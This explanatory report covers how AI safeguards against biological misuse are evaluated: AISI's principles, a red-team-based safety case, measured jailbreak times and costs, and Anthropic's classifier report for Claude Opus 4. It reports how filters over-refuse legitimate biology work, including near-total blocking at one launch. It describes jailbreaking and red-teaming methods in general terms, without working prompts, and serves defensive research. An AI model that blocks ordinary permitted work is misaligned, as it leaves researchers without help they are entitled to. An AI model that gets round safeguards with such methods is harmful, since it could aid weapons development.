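# Safeguard evaluations for biological misuse: testing whether AI refusals and filters hold in deployed models

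## What a biological safeguard evaluation tests

A biological safeguard evaluation tests whether an AI model, in the form available to users, withholds information that would help someone cause serious harm with a pathogen or toxin. The models are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Students, doctors and biologists use them every day, but the same knowledge of biology could help someone make a weapon, so the developers of the leading models add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with misuse, such as training it to decline certain requests or closing the accounts of people who keep making them.

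Concern about biological misuse has grown as models have improved. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company's Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give malicious users abilities they would find nowhere else. If that is right, preventing misuse depends heavily on the safeguards.

### Capability, uplift and safeguards

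Developers and outside researchers run several kinds of biological tests, and it is easy to mistake the result of one for an answer to the question another is meant to answer.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Researchers typically give the model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can score, and compare its results with those of other models or human experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, noted in a December 2024 taxonomy that evaluators run many of these tests before safeguards are added. This is because a refusal scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals or filters. Scores from the public version can understate what the model can do. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biological-risk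 nonprofit SecureBio, describes newer models that score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added safeguards that refuse risky biology tasks.

An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's ability to do something, compared with the other resources they could have used, usually an ordinary internet search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a lab. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group finished the core sequence of tasks. With so few finishers, the trial had little power to detect a modest effect. A later analysis that pooled all the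 tasks estimated the AI group's success at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The gap was much wider on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Part of the difference between the two studies is probably hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. But the models used in the laboratory trial were also less accurate than later ones. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the trial's conversations, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models of mid-2025 had frequently given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate,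 which makes the laboratory result dated.

The trial by Hong and colleagues also did not test safeguards, because it used models with their safety classifiers switched off. It therefore could not show whether a member of the public would have received the same help from the same company's product.

The Frontier Model Forum defined a safeguard evaluation as an assessment of the harmful knowledge or capabilities that remain once the protections are in place. It can be a benchmark, in which testers send a fixed set of requests and measure the refusal rate, the share that the system declines or blocks. The choice of requests depends on the misuse the testers have in mind, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published a method for this step. The evaluation can also be red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat the safeguards, adapting as they go, so that the developer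 can find and fix the weaknesses. Red-teaming measures robustness, which is how well a safeguard holds when someone is actively working against it. A benchmark is easy to repeat and allows comparison between models, but it does not capture how people adapt their requests after a refusal.

### The layers a request meets

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts the available measures into five groups by function:

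- capability limitation, which keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model;
- behavioural alignment, which trains the model to respond safely;
- detection and intervention, which spots dangerous use and stops it;
- access control, which settles who may use which abilities;
- ecosystem measures, which help others to defend themselves, for example the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

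The taxonomy also groups measures by whether they apply to the model, the system around it, or society at large. It is an inventory and does not identify which combination of measures works best. It also omits measures that protect the safeguards from attack. A developer could adopt most of the listed measures and still have weak protection, which is why testing is necessary.

The earliest layer of safeguards comes before training, when developers can filter hazardous material out of the data a model learns from. This is difficult because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge of pathogens can help both vaccine developers and attackers. A model may also piece together what was removed from the harmless material that remains. Scale AI and its research partners found that harmful knowledge may persist after such filtering in models trained on DNA and protein sequences.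 This is a serious problem for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter.

A system-level filter, a classifier separate from the main model, may next check a user's request to a commercial chatbot. Anthropic trains its filter using a written set of rules on what to allow and what to flag. When the filter on Fable 5 flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Opus 5 then replies, so the user does not necessarily see a refusal.

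The model may itself decline requests that get through, which is called model-level refusal. Developers produce it by training the model on examples of proper refusals, then rewarding the kinds of response that human or AI raters prefer. This training changes the model's behavior without removing its knowledge, so the Frontier Model Forum regards it as less dependable where outsiders can retrain the model, as they can with open weights.

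Another filter can check the model's answer. This helps when a request looks innocent but the answer is hazardous, though each extra check adds some delay.

The last layer is monitoring after the conversation, sometimes long after. Developers look for patterns across many exchanges that no single request would reveal, and can suspend or investigate an account. This requires records, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its current public model, sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring. Suspicious behaviour is hard to define, since a virologist's ordinary work may look alarming to an automated system, and the monitoring intrudes on privacy. A benchmark made of separate questions cannot measure this layer, because it contains no user history to examine. It can even penalise a developer for deliberately not refusing a request. As the Frontier Model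 Forum pointed out, an outright refusal may prompt a malicious user to change tactics and become harder to detect, so a developer might sometimes prefer to keep monitoring the user.

A second safeguard layer helps only if it catches harmful requests that the first one misses. Suppose a filter and the model's own training each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both layers, but if both layers miss exactly the same requests, 10% do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends layers with "uncorrelated failure modes" for this reason. There is some reason to doubt that a product has them when the company trains its filter and its model on the same idea of what a dangerous request looks like. Evaluators can find out by testing the layers separately as well as together.

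### One model, several products

A refusal rate means little unless the testers state which safeguards were on. A model tested through a programming interface may lack a filter that the same developer puts on its consumer app. Testers who assumed that both had the same safeguards would then underestimate the app's protection or overestimate the interface's, depending on which one they tested.

A safeguard evaluation needs to state the deployment configuration it tested, meaning the product, access tier, tools and active safeguards with which a developer offers a model. These can vary a lot while the model stays the same. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, describes one model offered under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so Anthropic offers it only to people and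 organisations it has vetted, an arrangement known as trusted access. On one coding benchmark, the model scored 55.8% as Fable and 60.9% as Mythos. Anthropic tested Fable with its public safeguards on and acknowledged that their interventions had probably lowered its scores.

Smaller settings also affect the results. In most Claude applications, a flagged biology request now goes automatically to Opus 5, a weaker model, but customers who connect their own software must set up that fallback themselves. The fallback also makes refusals harder to count. If the weaker model gives a polite and harmless reply, a tester who looks only for the words of a refusal would record a failure, while one who grades the content of the reply would record a success. This difference alone could lead two honest evaluations of the same product to report quite different refusal rates.

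Another reason to include tools in the description is that many models now work as agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps and can operate specialised biological software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators examine either one alone. Showing that a safeguard holds in a chat window therefore does not show that it holds when the same model can use biological software.

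### Two ways to be wrong

A safeguard can fail by letting through a request it should have stopped (a false negative) or by declining or blocking a legitimate one (a false positive, or over-refusal). Any system can eliminate false negatives by blocking everything, or false positives by blocking nothing, so a refusal rate on harmful requests is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmless ones.

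Blocking harmful requests without blocking legitimate ones is hard because harmful requests are so rare. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the vast majority of AI use in biology as legitimate, with a narrow set of information that developers should secure. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter would block 95 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

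| Illustrative figures | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 5 | 989,901 |

When honest users outnumber dishonest ones by ten thousand to one and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks is harmful. For harmful requests to make up even half of the blocked ones, that error rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Writing the rules more carefully won't remove this problem as long as the ratio of honest to dishonest users stays the same. A block is therefore very poor evidence against the person who made the request.

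The five requests that got through also matter because a determined user can try again, whereas the table treats each request as a separate event. The 95% refusal rate over a fixed list therefore doesn't measure the chance of stopping such a user. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring may catch the person before they succeed, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

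With Fable 5, Anthropic chose publicly between the two errors. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The filter included what the company calls a safety margin, meaning that it also blocked requests that were very probably benign but close to those the company considered harmful or dual-use. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. It gave no comparable number for harmful or dual-use requests that the filter misses. It wrote only that it had verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on such content, so readers can't tell whether the change weakened protection, or by how much.

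Professional biologists gained less from the change than patients and students did, because Anthropic still diverts requests in fields such as virology and drug development. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle on using the leading models in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Some of this frustration comes from requests that are truly ambiguous. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and a filter that has only the text of a request often cannot determine who sent it or why.

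### Why the test questions stay private

Published safeguard evaluations often omit important details, partly because a list of the questions that a safeguard fails to stop would help people who intend harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, calls this an information hazard. It also describes an attention hazard, the danger that a report introduces people to the idea of misuse. Publishing a test set can also make later results less reliable, because developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. The refusal rate on those questions will then rise whether or not protection has improved elsewhere.

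The brief proposes that evaluators publish the research question, the general method, the main findings, the study's limitations and an example question with anything hazardous removed. They would share fully specified misuse scenarios only with trusted researchers, companies and government agencies. They would disclose a specific weakness in a specific model only to those able to fix it, and could share it more widely once it is fixed or after a set period, such as twelve months. They may even need to withhold the model's name if the result would point people towards a weak one.

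These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from repeating the tests or judging whether the questions were hard. Evaluators can publish a success at once but must often withhold a failure until someone has fixed it, so the public record probably makes safeguards look somewhat better than they are. The Frontier Model Forum reported that some experts want a higher standard of openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and those details should contain less sensitive information. The same argument is somewhat weaker for a claim that safeguards work, because the evidence may include exactly which attacks the testers tried.

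## The UK AI Security Institute's method: from a misuse scenario to a test

Testers cannot choose sensible questions until someone has decided what a model's safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made that decision the first step of the method it published in February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The method applies to any kind of misuse, but AISI's own misuse testing concentrates on chemical, biological and cyber threats, where AISI thinks the harm could be particularly large. AISI published a template of questions for developers with the paper, and hoped that both would make safeguard evaluations more rigorous and more consistent across companies.

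### The five principles

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the post that introduced the paper, suggests rewriting one of the company's existing rules as a requirement. For example, a usage policy might forbid users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model, and the requirement would then be that the safeguards prevent users from being able to do so. A company can enforce the policy by closing accounts afterwards, but it needs a test to find out whether its safeguards meet the requirement. AISI also advises developers to name the relevant threat actors and state any assumptions.

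The choice of threat actor matters because a safeguard that stops a lone amateur may do little against a trained team. AISI built this distinction into its later work on fraud and cybercrime by giving each scenario three adversary profiles: people without technical skills, technically skilled individuals, and organised groups. Law-enforcement experts helped write the scoring rubrics, which measured whether a criminal could use an answer directly and whether it improved on a basic web search.

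Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use, which AISI sorts into three kinds. System safeguards, such as trained refusal and filters, stop people who already have access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep threat actors from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time. The list leaves out protection against model theft, although a thief could run a stolen model without its filters. It is also narrower than the Frontier Model Forum's inventory because AISI counts only technical measures that developers apply.

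The third principle concerns evidence, which developers can gather by red-teaming the whole system or its separate parts, running a fixed dataset of requests, or using AI to search for weaknesses automatically. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testing the parts separately locates a weak component, while testing them together can expose a failure in how components work together even when each works properly alone. AISI also wants third parties to gather evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

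People keep finding new jailbreaks, so a good result on release day may not last. Under the fourth principle, the developer therefore writes a plan for regular reassessment. Under the fifth, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and perhaps publishing a redacted version. Anthropic published a report of this sort for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, focused mainly on resistance to universal jailbreaks.

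None of the five principles sets a pass mark. The developer writes the requirement, chooses most of the evidence and decides whether it is enough, so a company could follow every step and still hold itself to a low standard. The main check on this is outside review, which AISI can recommend but not require. By May 2025 AISI was working on a pass mark. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the need for a metric of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that metric for each level of risk.

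### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such metric, the time it takes to get past the safeguards. The paper was a collaboration between researchers from AISI, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the research training programme MATS, and MIT.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, borrows this definition from a UK defence standard and describes two versions for AI misuse. In the first, an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous. In the second, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and relies on the measures that control it. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example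 of the second version for a hypothetical company whose capability evaluations have shown that its model could help someone cause harm.

The threat in the example is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The company has trained its model to refuse harmful requests, and it filters both requests and answers. It also checks customers' identities, bans those who make repeated suspicious requests, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

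To test the safeguards, specialists in the misuse scenario write a set of harmful requests. The set covers each stage of the route to harm, in about the proportions a malicious user would produce. The team that builds the safeguards does not see the requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too hazardous to show to testers, the company may substitute safer ones, but it must justify doing so, for example by showing that it trained its safeguards just as thoroughly on both.

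Red-teamers try to obtain the information in whatever wording and order they like. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. The company gets a curve for each red-teamer, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. The curve shows how long the safeguards delay a person who keeps trying, which a refusal rate does not.

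Account bans need separate treatment because testers who keep losing accounts have little time to test anything else. In the main test, the company leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team, which works only on the identity checks, helps determine the size of that penalty.

If the safeguards were updated only once a day, a tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update. Experts in the example judge that a real novice could use only about three answers a day. During the test, the company therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

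The company then enters the results in what the authors call an uplift model. It estimates the expected harm per year, R, in three situations: no AI assistant, an unprotected assistant, and a protected one. In each, the calculation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful attempt. The function p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

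Safeguards enter the calculation by changing p(t). Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day. After r requests, r/Q days have passed and the novice has reached some chance of success. With safeguards on, the same r answers cost an additional time E(r), which comes from the red-team curves. The novice therefore reaches the same chance of success later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

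A person with unlimited patience eventually succeeds despite the safeguards. Others give up sooner, when their chance of success is lower than it would have been without the safeguards, and this is how the model accounts for deterred misuse. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The company releases the assistant only if the uplift is below a threshold, which it sets by translating the risk levels in its safety policy into a quantity such as expected deaths per year. The paper gives no value for the threshold.

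Red-teaming continues after release. The hypothetical company commits to strengthening its safeguards or restricting access within one month if its forecasts show risk rising past the threshold. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards worthless. Risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on their example values. They also acknowledge that a month would be too slow for any harm a user could cause within days, and leave that case to future work.

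### Which inputs are measured

The final figure depends on several inputs that no red team can supply.

| Input | Source in the example |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team results, extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | A second red team, with expert adjustment for illegal methods |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model; requests per day | Expert estimates that draw on capability evaluations |
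| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgment |
| Attempts per year; time people will spend; damage per success | Expert judgment |

Only the first row comes mainly from measurement. Doubling either the number of attempts or the damage per success doubles the estimated risk, but both factors cancel out when a developer compares the protected assistant with the unprotected one. The method is therefore more reliable for estimating the share of risk that safeguards remove than the amount that remains, which is what the threshold applies to.

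Experiments could replace some of the judgment. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research should focus on measuring how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, whereas current evaluations emphasise benchmarks and red-teaming. Such increases are hard to measure, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to detect a modest one. AISI got clearer results by studying a narrower task, writing a laboratory protocol. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. But writing a protocol is only one step, and the uplift model requires the probability that a whole attempt succeeds, which no ethical experiment can measure.

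Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and list six assumptions, "some of which are false". They argue that a developer can make each assumption conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. But they also warn against taking this too far, because an evaluation that exaggerates risk can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

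The defence does not work well for the number of attempts, which the model holds constant with and without AI. A capable chatbot might attract people who would never have tried on their own. If the safeguards brought each person's chance of success back down to its level without AI, the calculated uplift would be zero, even though more people would try and more would succeed. Entering a larger number of attempts wouldn't correct this, because the same number would be used on both sides of the subtraction. The developer would have to be cautious about another input, perhaps by assuming a lower chance of success without AI. The simulation has a similar gap, since it leaves out people who would make an attempt only after hearing about a jailbreak.

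### Whether paid testers resemble attackers

The example relies on red-teamers being at least as good at evading safeguards as the novices they stand in for. To try to ensure this, Clymer and colleagues have the company recruit contractors with a record of defeating safeguards and pay them a bonus for raising the estimated risk. Members of the public can also join through a bounty programme, which pays them only when they succeed. No tester should hold shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

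The testers also work under easier conditions than an attacker would. They can start with the easiest requests, whereas an attacker needs particular answers at particular times. They can also submit answers repeatedly and learn each time how close they are. A novice doesn't get that feedback and may lose weeks to a wrong answer. These advantages make the safeguards look weaker than they would be against one novice of ordinary ability.

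Attackers may far outnumber testers, and only one attacker has to find a universal jailbreak and share it. To account for this, the method continues testing throughout deployment and lets the red team search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker could. Attackers can also use illegal methods that testers can't, so experts have to estimate how much time those methods would save. As a result, one of the few inputs that the company could otherwise measure depends partly on judgment.

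A harder problem is that the example covers only novices. The claim that the assistant cannot add serious risk in any other way rests on experts' reading of capability evaluations. That may have been reasonable for some models of early 2025, but it is harder to accept for a model as capable as Fable 5, which might also help people who already have training. A developer would then need a second safety case, with more skilled testers and different estimates of attackers' money and patience.

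The one-month deadline depends on the company keeping its word. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. His co-written article, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reports that companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and do not guarantee that they will act. A written deadline in a safety case would at least give outsiders a specific commitment to hold the company to.

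### How safeguards have held in practice

AISI has used expert time as a measure in its own tests of real products. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that AISI testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave prohibited answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak had grown, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second. AISI attributes progress of this kind to extra layers of protection, including real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of the weaknesses that testers find. In its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute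 gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government called the change a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The comparison covers only two systems, which AISI does not name, so it is weak support for a claim about model generations.

Seven hours would also add little to an attempt that lasts more than two weeks, as the safety case defines it. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so the user does nearly all the work at the beginning unless a ban or an update forces them to start again. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. It also cautions that even when a model answers, the answer may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to follow it. Expert hours are useful for comparing products, but a developer needs the rest of the safety case to estimate risk from them.

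The gains were uneven. AISI's experts needed many hours to jailbreak some recent systems, but simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on others of about the same age. Biology was among the best-defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI (2025) put the time needed at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Protection also varied within a single category of misuse, where AISI found that some models answered certain prohibited requests without a jailbreak. A fixed list of questions can easily miss these gaps, or can consist largely of questions that expose them, depending on how its writers chose the questions.

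AISI analysed attack data from a public competition and found that more capable models were not reliably safer. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into building and testing safeguards. A company therefore can't assume that its existing safeguards will suit a new model.

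Expert hours may also become a less reliable measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the searching, the time a human expert needs is no longer the minimum effort, and money may be the better unit. In July 2026 FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. This is a much stronger result than when AISI needed only 10 minutes, though $14,000 is less than half the novice's budget limit in the safety case.

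AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so other developers can eventually match a well-protected model and may release theirs with weaker protection or as open weights. Removing hazardous data before training may help with open-weight models, but AISI found in October 2026 that this protection does not necessarily survive further training of the biological models it tested. Strong safeguards on the leading products can still delay wide access to a dangerous ability, which gives governments and public-health bodies time to prepare. The delay may be short. In cybersecurity, AISI found in mid-2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

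## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which explains why the company believed the model's safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons were sufficient. The report is an early public example of the written justification that AISI wants developers to produce. Anthropic removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers.

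Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the protections a model needs as it becomes more capable, required the report. All earlier Claude models had been released under AI Safety Level 2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 (ASL-3) adds stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. It applies once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the decision to apply Level 3 as a precaution. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so the company could no longer rule out the need for Level 3.

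### Which threats count

The policy calls for safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model, and Anthropic conceded that people could reasonably disagree about what this requires. It chose a fairly modest reading, under which it would identify the most likely ways AI could help someone acquire and use a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would require it to guard against every path, however unlikely, or stop every attempt.

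Anthropic set no numerical target either, because it thought nobody had the real-world statistics to quantify the risk. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, ends in an estimate of expected harm that a developer compares with a threshold. Without a number, much depends on judgment, and Anthropic itself wrote the policy, interpreted it and decided that its own evidence was enough.

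Anthropic had in mind an attacker who has roughly an undergraduate science degree and needs a lot of help. After consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and experts at a Frontier Model Forum workshop, the company concluded that the most worrying projects take weeks or months, often fail, and would require a novice to ask the model dozens of questions. To get that much help despite the safeguards, the novice would probably need what Anthropic calls a highly effective universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in the domain and leaves the answers nearly as accurate and detailed as an unprotected model's.

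Anthropic stated that the new measures do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts. It also provisionally set aside short interactions, in which someone quickly gets a useful plan from the model and then spends months carrying it out without AI. Anthropic thought this less likely than prolonged use but said it could not be confident. The policy concerns all CBRN weapons, but the new filters at first covered only biological ones.

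Because of these exclusions, a tester shows that the safeguards fail under Anthropic's standard only by using one general approach to get detailed answers to most of a set of questions. A single prohibited answer is not enough. Refusal rates count answers separately, so they are only indirect evidence. The most relevant tests are long ones in which people keep trying and someone grades the answers they get.

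### The red-teaming of earlier classifiers

The main new safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, a set of language models that filter requests and answers. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of its models into three kinds: prohibited, permissible but close to a threat, and clearly permissible. Anthropic then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. The borderline examples train the classifiers on the legitimate biology they are most likely to block by mistake.

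Most of Anthropic's evidence from human testers came from a public challenge held before the release, in which people attacked an earlier version of the classifiers. Testers had to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader scored each answer against a rubric of details that an unprotected model usually gives, and returned the score to the tester.

Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and their average was 50. Testers who had already answered seven questions still spent at least three hours of active work on the last one. They had also needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader to answer the sixth question, help that a real attacker would not have.

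Four is the important number under Anthropic's threat model. The company would have had to give more weight to the 339 if it had been more worried about short interactions.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Averaged over the eight questions, jailbroken answers that passed scored about 4.8 on the rubric, while the helpful-only model scored about 7.0. But Anthropic acknowledged that testers moved on as soon as they passed a question. The average pass mark was about 4.4, so the scores may reflect where testers stopped more than how much they could have obtained. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the helpful-only ones (4.8 against 4.4), although Anthropic described the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher".

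An earlier study (Sharma et al., 2025) had a clearer result. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers, and participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the target questions in roughly as much detail as an unprotected model would.

### Automated tests before release

Anthropic ran automated tests on the classifiers it was preparing to release. Some of the tests measured coverage, meaning how much of the relevant biology the classifiers recognised.

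| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---:|
| WMDP, a benchmark of questions meant to stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |

Anthropic counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the request or the model's answer. It did not expect to block everything in the first two sets, which deliberately exclude the most hazardous questions. Some of the blocked questions may therefore have been harmless enough to answer, so the first two figures are hard to interpret, since a higher score could mean more over-refusal. The internal trial was closer to the threat Anthropic cared about, so its 100% block rate is more informative.

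Anthropic also tested robustness by disguising 25 harmful biology questions with a variety of known jailbreaks, which gave about 10,000 examples. It discarded those so complicated that even the helpful-only model could not answer them. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the rest. This is a strong result against familiar attacks, but the examples are all variations on 25 questions, and a determined attacker would look for a jailbreak that Anthropic did not know.

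### The bug bounty and a trial with novices

Anthropic offered testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and paid more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. It estimated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a high-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. Before Opus 4 launched, Anthropic ran a version of the programme with the security company HackerOne, using the new classifiers to protect an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It moved the programme to Opus 4 after the launch.

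This bounty and other red-teaming revealed several methods that could extract relevant information. In most cases the information was much poorer than an unprotected model's, but a small number of the jailbreaks were potentially effective. Anthropic reported finding effective remedies for all of them. It did not publish how many people took part or how many hours they spent, so the result is much harder to interpret than that of the public challenge.

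A bounty also has a weakness as continuing evidence that safeguards work, because few reports could mean either that the safeguards are strong or that few people are trying to break them. Anthropic therefore planned to track the number of active testers and look for signs that jailbreaks were worth more on the black market than it was paying.

Anthropic tested one expert's jailbreak in a small trial with novices. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. One group of eight had only the internet. A second also had a helpful-only model, and a third had a protected model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both other groups, and Anthropic found no statistically significant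 difference between the jailbreak group and the internet-only group.

This is better evidence than the rubric scores that a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, because it measures what people managed to do with those answers. But a group of eight is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and technical problems at the start disrupted the jailbreak group's work. Anthropic gave that group an extra day to compensate and checked that the tool was working. It also cautioned that other jailbreaks might reduce a model's abilities less.

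### How quickly Anthropic could repair a weakness

Anthropic expected people to keep finding jailbreaks, so part of its case depended on fixing them quickly. Its main technique is to have a language model write many variations on a reported jailbreak, then train a new classifier on them.

The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, which it divided by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the older attacks and tested it on the newer ones. The share of newer attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying a new classifier could take days.

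Dividing the data by date was sensible because it imitates the real problem of defending against later attacks. But the newer attacks came from the same red-teaming effort as the older ones, so they were probably fairly similar. Anthropic found that the technique also helps against unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, though less. Some attacks will need a new kind of defence, and Anthropic expected those repairs to take weeks or months.

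The repair also increased over-refusal. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably prevent this. If that failed, quick repairs might gradually make the model much less useful to biologists.

### Do the earlier results carry over?

In the two largest human tests, people attacked classifiers that Anthropic never released. The classifiers for Opus 4 were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and either change could make them easier to get past. The public challenge also used chemical questions, while the released classifiers covered only biological weapons.

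| Evidence | Classifiers | Attacks |
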